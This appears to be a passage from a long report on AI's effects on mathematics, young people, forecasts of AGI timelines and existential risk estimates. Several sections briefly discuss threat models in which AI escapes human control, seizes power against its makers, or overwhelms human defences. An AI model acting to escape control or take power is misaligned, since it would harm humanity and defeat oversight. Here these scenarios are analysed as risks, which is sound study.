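Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples were a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures don't support some mathematicians' earlier suspicion that AI was mostly good at finding counterexamples, which can be easier than building a general proof.

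Solving open mathematics problems has also become cheap. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, reports that in August 2026 OpenAI put the computing cost of finding solutions to the ten problems at roughly $2,000 in total. People then worked with the model to turn the arguments into papers.

Lists of successes can exaggerate, however, because they leave out failures. An Understanding AI comment that August noted that OpenAI had tried other problems without success, and that AI had solved 3 of the 50 open problems in a benchmark, mostly the less interesting ones. Several of the most famous results came later. Solved problems also vary greatly in importance, so Epoch AI relies on mathematicians to grade them (*About FrontierMath*). METR (2026) thinks mathematical discovery has probably sped up, but finds the value of the extra work hard to measure.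 In some areas the number of new papers has doubled in under a year, but many of them may matter little.

By late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI, according to "What does authorship mean in the age of AI?" (Quanta Magazine, November 2026). Mathematicians disagree with AI companies about who should get the credit, and the companies also disagree with one another. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for people. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic names Claude as the author.

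A deeper dispute concerns what mathematics is for. In September 2026, Terence Tao and other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". The 25 signatories accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that AI companies do harm by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They say mathematicians solve problems to understand something, and a solution is only a stand-in for that understanding. Before AI, anyone who proved a hard theorem had almost certainly understood a good deal along the way, so it made sense to reward the proof.

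Institutions that used proofs to judge people have had to find other methods. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its previous two editions, but its public list for 2027 had 1,665 (STOC 2027, "STOC 2027 Submissions", November 2026). Under the new rules, each author can submit at most five papers, every submission is published under its authors' names, and an author must explain the work in a video. Authors and reviewers may both use AI (STOC 2027 program committee, "STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies", 2026). Lance Fortnow writes in "How Will We Judge?" (November 2026) that some academics want universities to consider no more than three of a job candidate's recent works and test how well the candidate understands them.

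Mathematical work has several features that few other professions share. A proof-checking program can confirm that an argument is correct, so developers have a reliable signal for training AI, and researchers can discard thousands of failed attempts with little effort. The work also requires no laboratory, licence or patient's consent. Nurses and negotiators, by contrast, can't try something a thousand times and keep the best result.

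Not every mathematical result comes with a computer check. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that 30 mathematicians met at Harvard for a project called First Proof to grade AI's answers to ten research problems. Seven of the problems got a passing grade across four AI systems. Expert review can therefore stand in for a proof checker, but it is slow, and STOC's doubled workload shows how quickly experts can run out of time.

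Programming is the closest parallel to mathematics, since tests can catch many errors in code. Parts of accountancy, law and engineering also have answers that are easier to check than to produce. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be taking over these checkable tasks, which firms used to give to beginners. If so, mathematics may be a fair guide to some tasks within many professions, though a poor one to whole professions. Experience in mathematics also suggests that when work becomes easier to produce, the scarce skill is judging it. Professions then have a training problem, because people have usually learned to judge work by first doing a lot of it.

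### Young people and AI companions

The social effects are harder to measure than jobs or proofs. "Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions" (404 Media, November 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than others did.

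The survey can't show whether AI makes people lonely or lonely people turn to AI. Both could be true. To separate the two, researchers would have to follow the same people over time or randomly assign some people to use an AI companion. About 93% of those surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship, so the survey also offers little support for the idea that AI has replaced friendship.

Even so, this is a large change in a few years. Young people now ask chatbots for advice that they once would have sought mostly from family, friends and teachers. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' worry about AI's effect on culture. Whether it weakens young people's judgement depends on how often they follow the advice and whether they would have received better advice elsewhere.

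### Why the same data fit two forecasts

As of 2026, most workers in many industries don't use AI, some firms have yet to find uses for it, and productivity growth looks ordinary. This fits the view that AI will spread slowly, but people who expect radical disruption would predict much the same for 2026, since growth in Jones and Tonetti's model can look normal for decades before it explodes. Early effects would appear first in small groups, such as new graduates and mathematicians, and would hardly change a national average.

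The figures also reflect different generations of AI. The American payroll data end in June 2026 and the French hiring data in March, before most of that year's mathematical breakthroughs. Firms need time to buy a new model, learn to use it and change their hiring plans, so these studies mostly measure the effects of weaker systems.

The two forecasts differ more about what will happen next. If diffusion is slow and people adapt, the gap for beginners should level off as firms create new kinds of junior work, and experienced workers should continue to do well. If a radical change has begun, the gap should spread to older workers, firms should start dismissing people as well as hiring fewer, and firms that use AI heavily should shrink their workforces while their output grows. Productivity would eventually have to rise well above its recent range. By mid-2026 the gap for young Americans was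 still widening, but it had not spread to workers over 30 to a comparable degree.

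## What surveys and forecasts say

The data up to 2026 fit both gradual and radical change, so forecasts for the next few decades rest largely on judgement. Forecasters can give a probability for an event that has never happened, such as human extinction caused by AI. The reliability of that probability depends on who gave it, how the question was worded, and whether they had anything to gain from being right.

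### Probabilities without past cases

With no past extinctions to count, researchers ask people for their probabilities and test the same people on questions that time will settle.

The Brier score is a common test of forecasts. A forecaster who gives an event the probability q receives a penalty of (1 - q)² if it happens and q² if it doesn't. The score rewards honesty because forecasters can expect the smallest penalty when they give the probability they believe.

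Scoring forecasts this way is much less useful for rare disasters. If one forecaster gives a disaster a 0.4% chance, another gives it 3%, and it doesn't happen, their penalties are 0.000016 and 0.0009, a tiny difference. Telling the two forecasters apart would take something like 100 independent risks. The chance of at least one disaster would then be 95% if each risk were really 3%, compared with 33% if each were 0.4%. Forecasts of human extinction also couldn't be scored if it happened, because nobody would be left to do it.

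Organisers of forecasting tournaments can't pay people for being right about extinction. Some instead pay them for predicting what other forecasters will say, which encourages participants to take the question seriously but also to guess at the consensus.

The wording of a survey question can change forecasts about AI by decades. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, even though an occupation consists almost entirely of tasks. A year earlier, researchers had put the date for tasks at about 2060. The median respondent in 2023 also gave a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human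 control. Only about 15% of the people invited took part. They answered before most of the progress described in earlier sections, so the survey now mainly shows what researchers thought in late 2023.

A more recent question, from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked about AI progress by 2030. Respondents had to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress and could not reject all three, as *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out. The question also asked them to predict how the panel would vote, but the institute at first reported the answers as ordinary probabilities. A prediction that 25% of the panel will choose "rapid" might mean a one-in-four chance that everybody chooses it, or near certainty that a quarter will. The institute corrected its report after critics explained the mistake, according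 to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*.

Forecasts also depend on who makes them. A superforecaster is someone who has made unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters the institute consults were in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a tournament funded by US intelligence. They stayed accurate over several years, but the questions were about geopolitics and could be checked soon afterward. Experts know more about their subject, but people who already worry about a technology are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers.

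### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other global risks. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process meant to reward persuasive reasons as well as accurate predictions. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, then joined mixed teams, and then read another team's arguments.

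In the table below, a catastrophe means that at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people survive. The figures are each group's median estimate for the period up to 2100.

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.4% | 3% |
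| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was the most likely of these catastrophes, while experts thought AI was. The two groups' estimates were closest for a nuclear catastrophe, perhaps because both could draw on the same decades of history. Their estimates differed much more for extinction, with the experts' at least seven times as high as the superforecasters' for every cause.

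According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers had hoped that debate would narrow these gaps. Experts could supply knowledge and superforecasters skill at prediction, and both had money at stake. After four months and millions of words, the two groups still disagreed.

If participants had updated rationally on shared evidence, their forecasts should have moved closer together. One explanation for why this didn't happen is that they looked for evidence that supported what they already thought, especially when no result could prove them wrong. The forecasts partly fit this explanation. The people most worried about AI gave extreme answers about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everybody else was. This doesn't show that they were wrong about the risk, since the superforecasters had no feedback on the year 2100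 either.

Recruitment may have widened the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. About four in ten of the experts and one in ten of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading existential risk. A different set of AI researchers might have given lower figures.

### How the short-term predictions turned out

Participants also answered questions about the following few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known.

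Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Scores on three benchmarks, covering competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts, also rose faster than most participants expected. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

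The experts' better forecasts of AI progress don't necessarily mean that their warnings about AI deserve more trust, because they may simply have been more optimistic about technology. They also expected more progress than superforecasters in climate technology, and their forecasts there were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, against forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters.

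Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but the typical participant did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant's, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

The institute had also hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term views to trust. It found almost no relationship between how accurate participants' short-term forecasts were and how worried they were about extinction.

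The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to give their 0.4% figure less weight now than in 2022. Their forecasts closed a month before ChatGPT came out, and anyone who expects AI to improve slowly has less reason to think it could kill everyone by 2100. Their underestimates don't establish that 3% is right, because skill at a task such as winning a mathematics medal doesn't show that a system has the ability or tendency to kill anyone.

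### The Lancet Commission

In October 2026, a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* presented a study of global threats to health in this century. The study included the same two estimates of extinction caused by AI, 0.4% from superforecasters and 3% from AI experts. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) traces both to the 2022 tournament, so the Commission provides no independent support for them.

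Commissioners identified 17 threats and gave two of them "extinction potential", according to Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*. One is the malicious use of AI, including to make biological weapons, and the other is nuclear war followed by famine. The other 15 are:

- *Diseases and conditions*: antimicrobial resistance, naturally occurring pandemics, high blood pressure, obesity, poor mental health, childhood malnutrition and unhealthy ageing
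- *Habits and surroundings*: smoking, high alcohol use, air pollution and climate change
- *Social and political causes*: income inequality, low educational attainment, conventional armed conflict and the collapse of international aid for health

The list is so varied because the Commission defined a threat as one of the largest causes of future ill health that policy could change. It measured harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each of which is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. According to World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, the figure for each threat is the difference between a plausible best and a plausible worst future from 2025 to 2100, so it estimates avoidable harm rather than expected harm.

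Each of the 15 threats involves more than a billion avoidable DALYs, equivalent to about two Covid-19 pandemics. Obesity, which here includes poor diet and inactivity, is the largest at 23.1 billion, followed by low educational attainment and income inequality. The Commission's baseline forecast for all disease and injury between 2025 and 2100 is about 246 billion DALYs.

The Commission warns against adding the 17 burdens together, because it calculated each one separately and many of the same lost years are counted in several of them. For example, if a man with little schooling becomes obese and dies early of a stroke caused by high blood pressure, better education, weight loss or treatment might each have saved the same years of his life.

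The Commission left asteroids and supervolcanoes off the list because it thought them too unlikely before 2100. It also left out "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules, because nobody has made any and it is too early to quantify the danger. A co-chair called malicious AI a "wildcard", according to CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*.

If extinction took an average of 40 healthy years from each of eight billion people, the loss would be roughly 320 billion DALYs. A 0.4% chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of about 1.3 billion DALYs, only just above the threshold for a major threat, while a 3% chance would mean 9.6 billion, still less than half the figure for obesity. But DALYs don't count people who would never be born, which is the main reason many philosophers treat extinction as a special case.

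The tournament asked about extinction caused by AI in general, including by a system that escaped human control without anybody intending harm. The threat on the Commission's list is malicious use, which is only part of that, so the two groups' estimates of 0.4% and 3% are probably too high for it. But both figures date from 2022, and some people who work closely with AI have since given much higher ones. Anderson cites Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. These are personal judgements, as are the philosopher Toby Ord's widely quoted estimates, and journalists tend to repeat the striking ones.

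The Commission's main recommendations depend little on these probabilities. It wants governments to prepare health systems for a wide range of threats, invest much more in innovation and set up a permanent monitor to track the dangers.

### How large a change, and when

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers to a question that comes close to asking about radical disruption. The question uses the "Technological Richter Scale", devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. In April and May 2026, experts gave an average chance of 35% that AI would be at level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and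 11% for level 10. The last two figures together give about a one-in-three chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by then. Superforecasters gave almost the same answer.

Of the experts and superforecasters, 264 had also answered in 2025, which gives better evidence of changing opinion than two separate samples would. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly moved. The gap between experts and superforecasters thus narrowed by about half, though the 2022 debate had failed to bring the two groups together. Seeing newer AI systems may have changed superforecasters' minds more than the experts' arguments did.

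The panel also forecast the arrival of AGI, using a demanding definition. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. It must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. More than half the panel must also agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

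News reports often leave out the condition. Multiplying the two answers gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall chance passes 50% later, probably in the late 2050s.

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published dates more than twenty years earlier.

| Forecasters | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median 2050; middle half of the range 2039 to 2065 |
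| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | The same | Median 2047 |
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 |

The dates differ partly because they refer to different milestones. The 2027 date concerns only AI researchers at one company, and AI could replace them well before it could replace lawyers or managers.

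The last row is a fairer comparison with the panel's AGI because it covers virtually all tasks, though it requires the ability of top experts rather than the 90th percentile. The panel's conditions on price, sale and agreement would probably add only a short delay. If the first such system cost 50 times as much as human labour, and the cost of a given result fell threefold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated for the computation used in training, the system would meet the panel's price limit in about two years. Its release and the panel's agreement might take another year or two. The different milestones therefore explain perhaps five years of the gap. The remaining fifteen or more years reflect a real disagreement, mostly about whether AI that improves AI will quickly become good at everything else.

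The two forecasts also rest on different evidence. The panel answered before most of the mathematical results of 2026. The AI Futures Project changed its mind mainly because of a study of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November. METR spent 11 weeks on the study, had access to internal data and interviewed staff. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, METR estimated that scores on a combined set of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

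Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the team. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, the median date for AI that can replace human researchers was February 2027. Simpler methods, such as extending the recent trend in a straight line, gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

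These methods agree partly because most of them start from the same company's data. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, by the same arithmetic, AI would add only 8% to the pace of progress. METR described the 80% as very uncertain. It also removed from the public version its evidence that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. The study is a good reason to take a date in the next few years seriously, but outsiders can't check the step that most of the forecast depends on.

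The team's record is mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as their scenario had predicted, which they later revised to about 75%. Yet by November they thought AI's effect on the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Both can be true because progress on tests can differ from the speedup in research.

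Their dates have also moved repeatedly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported only slight changes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They also criticised their earlier reliance on METR's time horizon, because nobody knows how long a task AI must complete before it can replace a programmer. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows other forecasters' dates moving earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. The latest model release may strongly influence a forecast made during one of these swings.

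In the short term, the panel has made the opposite mistake and expected too little progress. Experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

The 2022 tournament's range of 0.4% to 3% is best read as a record of disagreement rather than a margin of error around a measured risk, and the true risk could be outside it. Averaging the two figures would look more precise but add no evidence. The estimates do show that the fear of extinction from AI isn't confined to a few enthusiasts, since even a sceptical group that expected slow progress didn't put the risk near zero.

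Some decisions don't require knowing which estimate is right. Among eight billion people, a 0.4% risk of extinction means 32 million expected deaths, and a 3% risk means 240 million. Either would justify far more than token spending on prevention, if the spending reduces the risk. The gap between the estimates matters more when safety would mean giving up large benefits, for example if a country is considering whether to delay AI that might cure major diseases.

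A government that plans only for radical change from AI in 2050 would be badly unprepared if Lifland and colleagues are right, while one that plans only for 2027 might waste money and lose public trust. Governments can adopt policies that are useful on either date, such as better monitoring of what AI can do inside companies, without first settling which date is right.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has said so, that would be strong evidence against the superforecasters' view of AI progress, but estimates of the probability of extinction would still depend on judgement.

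## How one global risk can raise or lower another

The 2022 tournament asked about AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens separately, so its figures for AI may leave out some of the danger that AI adds. If AI helped somebody make a deadly virus, forecasters might well count the deaths under pathogens. The dangers also affect one another. A war between nuclear powers, for example, would probably leave countries less able to contain an epidemic or supervise AI.

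A direct risk is a danger that could itself cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered virus. A risk factor makes catastrophes from other causes more likely or more harmful. *Existential risk factor*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the term "security factor" for something that makes such catastrophes less likely. AI could be a direct risk if it escaped control, a risk factor if it helped a terrorist, and a security factor if it helped a laboratory find a vaccine in time.

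### Ord's estimates

Toby Ord popularized the distinction in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, which also gives his personal estimates of existential risk over the next hundred years.

| Source of risk | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|
| AI not aligned with human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers from human activity, such as lasting dystopia | 1 in 50 |
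| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |

Ord puts the total at about one in six. War between great powers has no row of its own because he treats it as a risk factor. He guesses that the total would be about a tenth lower if we knew that the great powers would not fight each other this century. That is a drop of about 1.7 percentage points, or seventeen times his figure for nuclear war. War matters this much in his account because it could also push countries to develop biological weapons or build AI carelessly.

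Other guesses about war vary widely. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance that war will directly cause an existential catastrophe in the next century at between 0.05% and 2%.

Ord warns that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, considers even that range too precise for the subject, and points out that Ord's estimate for AI is ambiguous. It clearly covers a system that seizes power against its makers' wishes, but it is unclear whether it covers AI that faithfully serves a tyrant or upsets the nuclear balance as a side effect of normal use. If the estimate leaves these cases out, the risk from AI is higher than the one in ten Ord gives. If it includes them, anyone who adds AI's effect on nuclear war to the total is counting it twice.

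Even rough figures can show where a risk factor would matter most. If AI doubled the existential risk from nuclear war, Ord's estimate of total existential risk would rise by 0.1 percentage points, compared with more than 3 percentage points if it doubled the risk from engineered pandemics. But this comparison covers only existential risk, so it leaves out a nuclear war from which civilisation recovered.

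Four years later, Ord judged in *The Precipice Revisited* that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. People had reduced the climate danger by cutting emissions below the worst projections. Scientists had also found that an extreme response to a given amount of carbon was less likely than they had feared, so the danger had always been smaller than it looked. He thought nuclear risk was higher because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the likelihood of a new arms race. He also expected language models to help more people learn how to engineer pathogens, unless developers removed that ability.

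### AI as a risk factor

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) mapped how AI well short of human level might add to these dangers. Their diagram covers AI's effects on relations between states, companies and citizens, on cybersecurity and on public information. Arrows link these effects to the sources of existential risk that each effect could worsen.

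In the diagram, rivalry between states affects five of the six sources of risk, more than any other factor. A race to build better AI could turn into a military confrontation, tempt developers to skip safety work, and use up money and attention that governments need for other dangers. Surveillance has only one arrow, which leads to a repressive regime that nobody can remove. Cyberattacks add to risk in the diagram only by making states more hostile to one another.

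Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest that the number of arrows on their map might roughly indicate importance, though they call any such conclusion speculative. Counting arrows is a poor measure because one strong effect can outweigh five weak ones. They also deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits, so the map can't show whether AI raises or lowers risk overall. It is more useful as a checklist of effects to measure.

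Many of the links between risks depend on how people react. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, calls these second-order effects and gives the example of AI causing mass unemployment, which then leads to political breakdown. They are harder to predict than direct effects because people may respond differently. The same layoffs might lead to riots in one country and a generous welfare programme in another.

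### Risks that build up and risks that pass

A state risk lasts as long as the world stays in a certain condition. There is some chance of nuclear war in every year that countries keep nuclear weapons, and of an asteroid strike in every year that nobody can deflect asteroids, so the chance that a state risk causes a disaster grows with time. A transition risk comes from passing through a change, such as building the first AI far more capable than people, and most of the danger ends when the change is over.

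A small change in the yearly level of a state risk can add up to a large change over several decades. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war is 0.5% a year. The chance of at least one war in 30 years is then about 14% (1 − 0.995³⁰). That would rise to about 19% if AI raised the yearly chance to 0.7%, and fall to just under 9% if AI lowered it to 0.3%, perhaps by making false alarms easier to recognise.

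How long the effect lasts matters as much as its size. If AI raised the annual risk to 0.7% for only five years, before countries adapted, the chance over 30 years would be just under 15%. The calculation assumes that each year is independent of the last, which is unrealistic because dangerous years tend to cluster in crises. It also does not model how AI might cause a war.

### When delaying AI lowers total risk

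The distinction matters for whether to slow AI down. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) treats building superintelligence (AI much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field) as a transition risk. Delay gives researchers more time to make it safe, but also leaves people exposed for longer to dangers that a safe superintelligence might remove.

McAleese guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would cut this by about one percentage point. By Ord's figures, the state risks (nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural disasters) add up to about 0.003% a year. On these estimates, a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

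The risk from other new technologies is closer to the risk from AI. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics, unforeseen dangers and other dangers from human activity combine to about 8% over the century, compared with 10% for AI. McAleese concludes that if the risk from these other technologies is higher than the risk from AI, or rising, it might be safer to build superintelligence sooner.

Whether a delay lowers total risk depends on how much each risk changes in a year, not on which total is larger. Spread evenly over the century, the 8% risk is about 0.08 percentage points a year, while a year of safety research is supposed to remove one full point. On these numbers, delay lowers total risk by a wide margin until the safety research is nearly finished. If the whole 8% fell within the next ten years, each year of delay would add 0.8 points, leaving a net benefit of only 0.2 points.

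Most of the case for delay therefore rests on the guess that a year of research removes a full percentage point of risk. But researchers may learn little about a system that doesn't exist yet. McAleese expects their work to become more relevant as superintelligence gets closer, which suggests that a year's pause would be worth more shortly before it arrives than long before. A pause could even increase the risk if only the careful developers stopped. Computer chips would also keep getting cheaper during the pause, so more groups might be able to build superintelligence afterwards, including some with no safety staff.

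The argument for hurrying also relies on a weak assumption, that a safe superintelligence would end the other dangers. In Forethought's coup scenarios, AI does exactly what its owner wants, and the owner uses it to seize power. A superintelligence that obeyed one government might also frighten a rival into attacking.

The calculation counts only existential risk, so it leaves out catastrophes from which people recover. If the chance of nuclear war were a constant 0.5% a year, the chance of one during a fifty-year delay would be 22%. If superintelligence could prevent such wars, that would be a very strong reason not to wait, but it barely affects the result. The calculation also leaves out people who might die of diseases that AI could have helped to cure.

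McAleese favours slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, so that delaying AI doesn't leave people facing engineered pandemics with no better defences. This is sensible in principle, but it requires cooperation between countries, which an AI race would weaken. The case for delay holds even if the figures for nuclear war and climate change are badly wrong. It depends much more on whether all developers would stop and whether researchers could use the time well.

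### What multiplication hides

FAS organises its discussion of AI with a formula common in American security agencies:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat is who might do harm and how capable they are. Vulnerability is how easily they could succeed, and consequence is the damage if they do. Suppose criminals try to break into 100 hospitals' computers a year and demand a ransom. If 30% of the attempts succeed and each success costs $1 million, the expected loss is 100 × 0.3 × $1 million, or $30 million a year.

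If AI raised all three numbers by half, the loss would more than triple, to about $101 million. Under the same formula, halving any one of the numbers halves the loss. A hospital that can't stop criminals from trying can therefore still reduce its loss by fixing its software or keeping spare copies of its records.

The formula treats the three numbers as independent, but criminals choose their targets. Suppose half the hospitals are well defended, so that 10% of attacks on them succeed, while 50% of attacks on the other half succeed. The average is 30%, as before. But if the criminals attack only the weaker half, 50 attempts succeed and the loss is $50 million, even though no hospital has become easier to attack. AI that helped criminals find weak targets could raise the loss without changing any of the averages in the formula.

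Consequences can also create new threats, since ransoms pay for further attacks. Damage doesn't always come as separate $1 million losses. FAS cites NotPetya, malicious software that spread automatically between connected systems and caused disruption far beyond its original target. FAS calls the formula a heuristic rather than a literal equation, and warns that threat and vulnerability become harder to distinguish in complex, tightly connected systems.

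Expected loss can also make very different dangers look the same. Thirty attacks costing $1 million each have the same expected loss as a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $30 billion attack. A health service could probably absorb the thirty attacks, but the $30 billion attack might stop it from functioning.

### Catastrophes that accumulate

Multiplying three numbers works best for analysing a single attack or accident. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that an existential catastrophe might not have a single cause. In a "decisive" catastrophe, one extremely capable AI system overwhelms human defences. In an "accumulative" one, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

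The paper illustrates this with a fictional world in 2040. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments and companies watch people constantly. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust official information, and governments are too absorbed in their own emergencies to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

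Unlike in gradual disempowerment, the institutions in Kasirzadeh's scenario stop working.

The study of "polycrisis" gives a more general account of how crises combine. In *Global polycrisis* (2024), Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues distinguish slow stresses, such as rising inequality, from the sudden events that trigger a crisis. They describe three ways in which a crisis in one system can become linked to a crisis in another:

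- *Shared stresses* weaken several systems at once. If AI put many people out of work, for example, it could strain both public finances and trust in government.
- *Chain reactions* carry a crisis from one system to the next, as when a power cut stops payments and then food deliveries.
- *Feedback* runs in both directions. People who distrust their government may ignore its advice in an epidemic, and the higher death toll then gives them more reason to distrust it.

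One crisis can ease another as well as worsen it. Lockdowns during the Covid-19 pandemic temporarily cut carbon emissions, and a frightening near miss can persuade rivals to cooperate. Anyone using the model to forecast would have to estimate how strong the links are, and whether those that ease a crisis outweigh those that worsen it.

The most serious objection to accumulative existential risk is that societies have collapsed before without ending humanity or preventing recovery. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than past civilisations, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread around the world, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is weak evidence that the damage would be permanent. An accumulative global catastrophe is therefore much more plausible than an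 accumulative existential one.

Martin reaches a similar judgement in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*. He rates "decay", in which AI makes society more fragile without one decisive disaster, as highly plausible but only low to moderate in severity, because it has no obvious path to existential catastrophe. He makes an exception for decay in which very destructive weapons become widely available. He says his ratings come from intuition.

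Kasirzadeh proposes that regulators in different sectors share data to spot harms that build up across sectors. This monitoring would help even if those harms led to a catastrophe that was not existential. It is hard to know what level of harm should cause alarm, and Kasirzadeh leaves open how to set such thresholds.

### Damage to public knowledge

People need roughly accurate information to deal with almost any danger. In a pandemic they have to decide whether to be vaccinated, voters have to judge climate policies that take decades to work, and leaders in a nuclear crisis need to know whether an attack is real. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen therefore treat damage to public knowledge as a factor in many risks. They also say that convincing fakes let guilty people dismiss genuine evidence as fabricated.

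A small change in what people believe can have a large effect near a threshold. Suppose that in a simplified epidemic, each infected person would infect 2.5 others if nobody were immune, and a vaccine gives complete protection. The outbreak shrinks if more than 60% of people are vaccinated and grows if fewer are. A campaign that cut vaccination from 62% to 57% would turn a shrinking outbreak into a growing one, while a cut from 90% to 85% would not.

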